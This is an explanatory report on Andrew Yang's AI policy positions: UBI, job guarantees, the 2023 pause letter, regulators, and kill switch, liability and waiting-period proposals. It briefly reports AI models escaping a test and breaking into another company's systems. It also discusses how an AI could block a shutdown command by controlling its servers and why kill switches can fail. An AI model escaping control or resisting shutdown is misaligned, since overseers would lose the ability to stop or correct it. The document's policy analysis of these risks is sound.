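The experiment is weaker evidence about a national UBI after mass layoffs. The participants had low incomes and knew the money would end after three years, while Yang is worried about professionals with mortgages. Donors supplied the money, so nobody's taxes rose, and there were too few recipients to affect local rents or wages. Jobs were also plentiful for much of the period. If AI eliminated millions of jobs, a small drop in people's willingness to work would matter less, because they would have fewer jobs to turn down.

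Two nonprofits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, have begun paying $1,000 a month for a year to people who have lost jobs, pay or opportunities to AI. The payments go to the kind of people Yang wants to help, but the first group has only 25 to 50 members, too few to detect anything but very large effects.

### Guaranteed jobs instead of guaranteed income

The main alternative to a UBI is a federal job guarantee, which would offer paid work to anyone who wanted it. Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026) reported in October that Representative Ayanna Pressley, a Democrat, had reintroduced a resolution calling for one. Participants would earn at least $25 an hour in locally run jobs.

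Full-time work at that wage pays $52,000 a year, more than four times the Freedom Dividend, and the government would pay only the people who signed up. If 14 million people signed up, matching the low end of Yang's forecast for lost office jobs, their wages would cost $728 billion, less than a quarter of the cost of a UBI. Supervision, equipment and benefits would add to that. Because $25 an hour is close to the median American wage, many people who already have jobs might also apply, which would raise the cost further.

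Supporters also think people need work for reasons besides money. Casar would spend AI tax revenue on creating jobs. The TaxProf Blog interviewee wants a new federal agency to fund jobs, and called a small UBI "dystopic" because Americans want to contribute. Yang replies that existing benefits can stop people from contributing. On Moonshots he described a woman in Iowa who was afraid to volunteer because someone might see her looking healthy and she might lose her disability check. She wouldn't risk losing a UBI by volunteering, though a UBI wouldn't help her find something to do.

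Yang also prefers cash because it is quick. The government can send money to bank accounts almost immediately, while local agencies would need time to find useful work for thousands of laid-off accountants. Many of the jobs might not suit them. Yang noted that home health aides earn about $35,000 on average and often quit, and joked that he wanted to quit after trying the work for a day. A guaranteed $52,000 would attract more people to jobs like that, but the work would still be just as isolating.

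Other proposals also center on work. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) collects endorsements of a bill that would tax big technology companies to pay for training, paid work that earns a credential, and a stronger safety net. In *America's AI boom is a jobs opportunity*, Chavez-DeRemer (2026) rejects a UBI and points to electricians and pipefitters earning six figures by building data centers and power plants. Yang likes the trades too, and thinks plumbers are safe from robots for at least 10 years, but he told Moonshots that the country could not employ ten times as many of them.

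### Lowering the cost of living

Yang wants businesses to respond to AI by lowering the cost of living. In *Andrew Yang says the next startup wave isn't building AI*, Herrera (2026) reports his argument that AI will hold down wages and so create an opening for companies that cut household bills. His examples are Mark Cuban's Cost Plus Drugs and his own phone company, Noble Mobile. He thinks startups should tackle housing, food and fuel next, but investors want AI companies.

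On Moonshots, Yang said that Americans spend an average of $83 a month on wireless service and Europeans $35. Closing the gap would save each customer $576 a year, or about two and a half weeks of the Freedom Dividend. He ranked wireless last among eight household expenses, with housing and healthcare at the top. He blamed much of the housing problem on local zoning rules, which a startup can't repeal. He conceded that cheaper wireless service might not be enough.

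Yang also profits if readers take his advice, and *Tax the Bots* ends by offering them three months off their bill at Noble Mobile.

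## What does Yang say about regulating AI, pausing it and catastrophic risk?

In 2023 Yang backed a pause in AI development, and in 2026 he backed a kill switch for dangerous AI systems. He has also said that AI could "destroy us", though he talks much more about jobs.

### The pause letter

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, Yang signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model at the time. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the letter, and Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed it. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not stop voluntarily.

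The letter's signatories asked whether people should automate all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, risk losing control of their civilization, or let machines flood them with propaganda. Yang had built a presidential campaign on the question about jobs. The signatories also wanted AI-specific regulators and legal liability for harm caused by AI, and Yang later called for both.

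He gave his reasons for signing in two interviews that April. He told Vanham that a company using AI can't easily know "what's inside the wiring", and that even the developers sometimes can't explain how a system reached its answer. Companies could pay for monitoring, tell customers where they use AI and ask them to report any problems. Otherwise they could only "hope for the best" or avoid AI. He thought safeguards were ideally the government's job.

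These are good reasons to be careful with AI, but they don't support this pause very well. GPT-4 was already on sale and would have stayed on sale under the letter's terms. A company worried about unexplained answers in April 2023 would still have had that worry in October.

Yang's other reason fits the letter better. He said in Fox Business' *Former presidential candidate warns AI could ‘destroy us’* that technology companies want to go as fast as possible because they are in a race, and "in that kind of context, bad things are likely to happen." A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. A general pause could work because no company would fall behind the others.

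Within days of the letter, Reason's science correspondent argued in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause'* (Bailey, 2023) that a pause was a bad idea and would fail anyway. Bailey objected to the demand that companies develop powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be good. He thought this required nearly perfect foresight, and that people are terrible at predicting the future. His examples were the failed predictions that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s and that 10 million driverless cars would be on the roads by 2023. Bailey preferred OpenAI's approach of releasing weaker systems first and learning from their mistakes. He expected a pause to delay the benefits of AI, and he doubted that China would take part.

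Driverless cars have not arrived as predicted, which is awkward for Yang, who spent 2019 warning about them. But trial and error works only when people can recover from the errors, and if forecasts are unreliable, that includes the reassuring ones. The point about China is harder to answer.

Bailey was right that the pause would not happen. No leading AI company paused, and no government forced one to. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The letter's failure doesn't show whether a pause would have made AI safer.

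### A regulator for AI

Yang also wanted a permanent regulator. He told Fox Business that the country needed an "AI-dedicated body" that understood the technology's different uses. In Politico's *5 questions for Andrew Yang* (June 2023), he described a nimble group of regulators in direct contact with the companies that build and deploy AI.

The idea goes back to his presidential campaign, when he proposed a federal Department of Technology. In his campaign policy, which survives in a forum post titled *Andrew Yang Policy on REGULATE AI AND OTHER EMERGING TECHNOLOGIES*, he warned that the country was entering a new world with no idea how to regulate it.

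A specialist agency could write different rules for different uses of AI. Yang praised a company that uses it to help Alzheimer's patients and also worried about criminals who clone a relative's voice to ask for money, and one set of rules would suit these cases badly. But regulators who talk constantly to a handful of companies also depend on them for information and may come to share their outlook. The close contact Yang wanted for the sake of speed would make that more likely.

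Yang had little faith in the government that would have to run the agency. When Rob Wiblin asked him about AI risk on the 80,000 Hours podcast in late 2021, Yang wondered who would provide the guardrails people talked about. He thought the government didn't understand AI and mostly didn't care. He joked to Politico that Washington was on a "25-year tape delay", though he did not expect it to take 20 years to act on AI.

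Yang's solution was to change how the country elects its politicians. He told Politico that ranked-choice voting and nonpartisan primaries would do more than anything else to improve technology policy, because politicians would have to please the general public instead of a small group of party voters. This may be true, but reformers have to win such changes state by state, and he said in the same interview that AI would develop extraordinarily quickly.

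Congress has still not created the agency. In February 2026, Yang wrote that it was too late to contain AI and that politicians would not stop it, but in September he was asking them to restrain it.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the measures he proposed in September would let companies go on building AI. Events may also have changed his mind about what was politically possible. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) recount in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that several AI systems had gone "rogue" over the summer. They also cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused.

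### Kill switch, liability and waiting periods

In September 2026, Yang called for a kill switch, waiting periods and liability for frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models at a given time. All three are common ideas in AI policy, and how strict they are depends on the details.

A kill switch is a required ability to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system. This is fairly simple when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the company can stop answering requests and cut the model off from the internet. A law would still have to specify who can order a shutdown and how dangerous a system must be before they can order one.

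Liability would let people harmed by an AI system sue the company that built it. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's records. Under a negligence rule, the hospital would have to prove that the developer had failed to take reasonable precautions. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the damage even if it had been careful. "Liability" could mean either rule, and strict liability would cost companies far more.

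This measure fits Yang's low opinion of Washington, since it would give companies a financial reason to be careful even if officials didn't understand the technology. It works best for harms a company can afford to pay for. A developer worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so the threat of trillions in damages would not deter it much more than damages just large enough to bankrupt it. The measure also couldn't make a company pay for human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

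A waiting period would normally delay a finished model's release so that outsiders could test it. The delay's value depends on how long it lasts, who does the testing and whether a bad result can block the release. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary version, asking companies to give officials access to models with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days before wider release, according to an August news report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Yang's proposal would add most if it made the wait compulsory and let officials stop a release.

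But delaying a release does not prevent accidents inside the company. The best-known incident of the summer happened while OpenAI was testing its models, and a longer delay would have meant more of that testing.

Within days of Yang's call, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order asking an expert panel to develop new safety measures. Newsom wanted a kill switch to be one of them (Chen, 2026, *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*). Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Yang's three measures would allow a company to build superintelligence if it waited, kept a way to turn the system off and paid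 for any damage.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress already had a kill switch bill when Yang made his proposal. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on July 23, 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. More serious incidents would lead to more severe orders. Companies would also have to report incidents and preserve the records so investigators could learn what went wrong.

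Yang is not among the supporters named in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. They were all advocacy groups, so his absence doesn't suggest that he opposed the bill. A representative of FLI, which had published the pause letter, supported it. Like Yang, FLI was now backing a way to stop dangerous systems after companies had built them.

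Klaassen and Frazier criticize the bill because they think it is dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. Lieu and Moran do name an official, the Secretary of Homeland Security, but the secretary works for the president. A president could threaten to shut down a company he disliked by claiming its model was dangerous. Clear legal thresholds and quick court review would reduce that risk.

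A shutdown would also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) noted that businesses could suddenly lose a model they depend on. As companies hand over more work to AI, which Yang expects, a shutdown would do more damage and officials would be more reluctant to order one.

*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, went further in its headline. It dismissed the bill as policy inspired by science fiction, in which an AI attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers. A kill switch does create a security problem, because a hacker or foreign government that gained control of it could turn off AI systems across the country. The switch could also fail, as in the password example, if it only sends a command to the AI's own servers.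 An AI that controls those servers could block the command, and someone would have to cut the power.

Wintermeier, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, argues in *Why calling for a ‘kill switch’ is the wrong way to think* that the metaphor hides how AI models work and how they get out of control. A light has one switch, but a company may run thousands of copies of a model in several data centers. A developer also can't shut down copies of its model that other people have downloaded to their own computers. A kill switch therefore offers the most protection against models that the public can't download.

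Lieu answered the objection that the government already has enough power. On June 12, the Commerce Department used an export control order to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline because officials thought the models' safeguards against catastrophic cyberattacks were too weak. Lieu pointed out that Washington had to improvise with a trade rule that had no defined thresholds and gave it no option between doing nothing and a shutdown "felt around the world".

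This is a good answer to people who fear giving officials a new power. Officials have already shut down models under a law written for something else, and a law written for the purpose could at least set limits. It doesn't address the worry about hackers. The bill also wouldn't settle the larger question of extinction. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, one of the groups supporting the bill, called it a great step but said more work was needed on the danger from superintelligent AI.

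### Slowing down with China

American laws also can't slow down Chinese companies, which was one of Bailey's objections to the pause in 2023. In his Triggernometry interview of November 2026, Yang urged the United States and China to slow AI development and cooperate on managing its risks, International Business Times reported.

His call follows from what he said in 2023 about companies. Each country has reason to hurry if it thinks the other won't stop, even if both would be safer going slower. An agreement could remove that reason, but only if each side could check that the other was keeping it. That would be harder than counting missiles, because AI models are trained in data centers that also do ordinary work, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. The two governments would also have to agree on what to limit, such as the size of training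 runs or the release of dangerous models.

The politics are difficult too. President Trump said in September that he had no concerns about AI causing extinction (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Chinese models that anyone can download were quickly catching up with American ones. That makes American companies harder to persuade to slow down, since they would be giving up a shrinking lead. It also makes an agreement more necessary, because restrictions on American companies alone would cover less and less of the world's powerful AI.

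### Extinction, jobs and unrest

In 2021, before ChatGPT, Yang told 80,000 Hours that he was "a little bit less concerned" about the singularity, the idea that AI will improve beyond human control. But he agreed that even a minuscule threat to the species would justify spending trillions of dollars. Asked how humanity was most likely to fail, he named climate change and authoritarianism. He expected AI to do harm by increasing inequality.

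By April 2023 he sounded more alarmed. He told Fox Business that AI could be a force for progress, "but it can also destroy us at the high end." When a friend asked him for the worst that could happen, he named unwarranted military conflict, mass identity theft and criminals imitating people's relatives on the phone. A war could be catastrophic, but these are all things people might do with AI, or let it do by mistake, and none requires a machine that escapes human control.

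The Triggernometry interview also touched on a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone. This is weak evidence of Yang's own estimate, because people in the industry often give figures of that size and he often repeats what they tell him. Belief in such a risk is common among them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who gave up his unvested shares to leave Anthropic, wrote in September that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade.

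Yang's own warnings are mostly about job losses and the unrest that could follow, though he also told Triggernometry that AI would replace the higher-order thinking of a whole generation. He has given numbers and dates for job losses and described their effects in detail, including those on dry cleaners, but he has never explained in similar detail how AI might escape control or kill people.

His proposals for regulation therefore address the danger he says least about. An AI system that takes over an accountant's work is doing what its owner wants, so nobody would use a kill switch on it. The accountant usually couldn't sue the developer either, because courts don't compensate people for losing a job to better software. A waiting period might delay the layoff by a few months. Even if Congress adopted all three of his September measures, most of the job losses he predicts could still happen.
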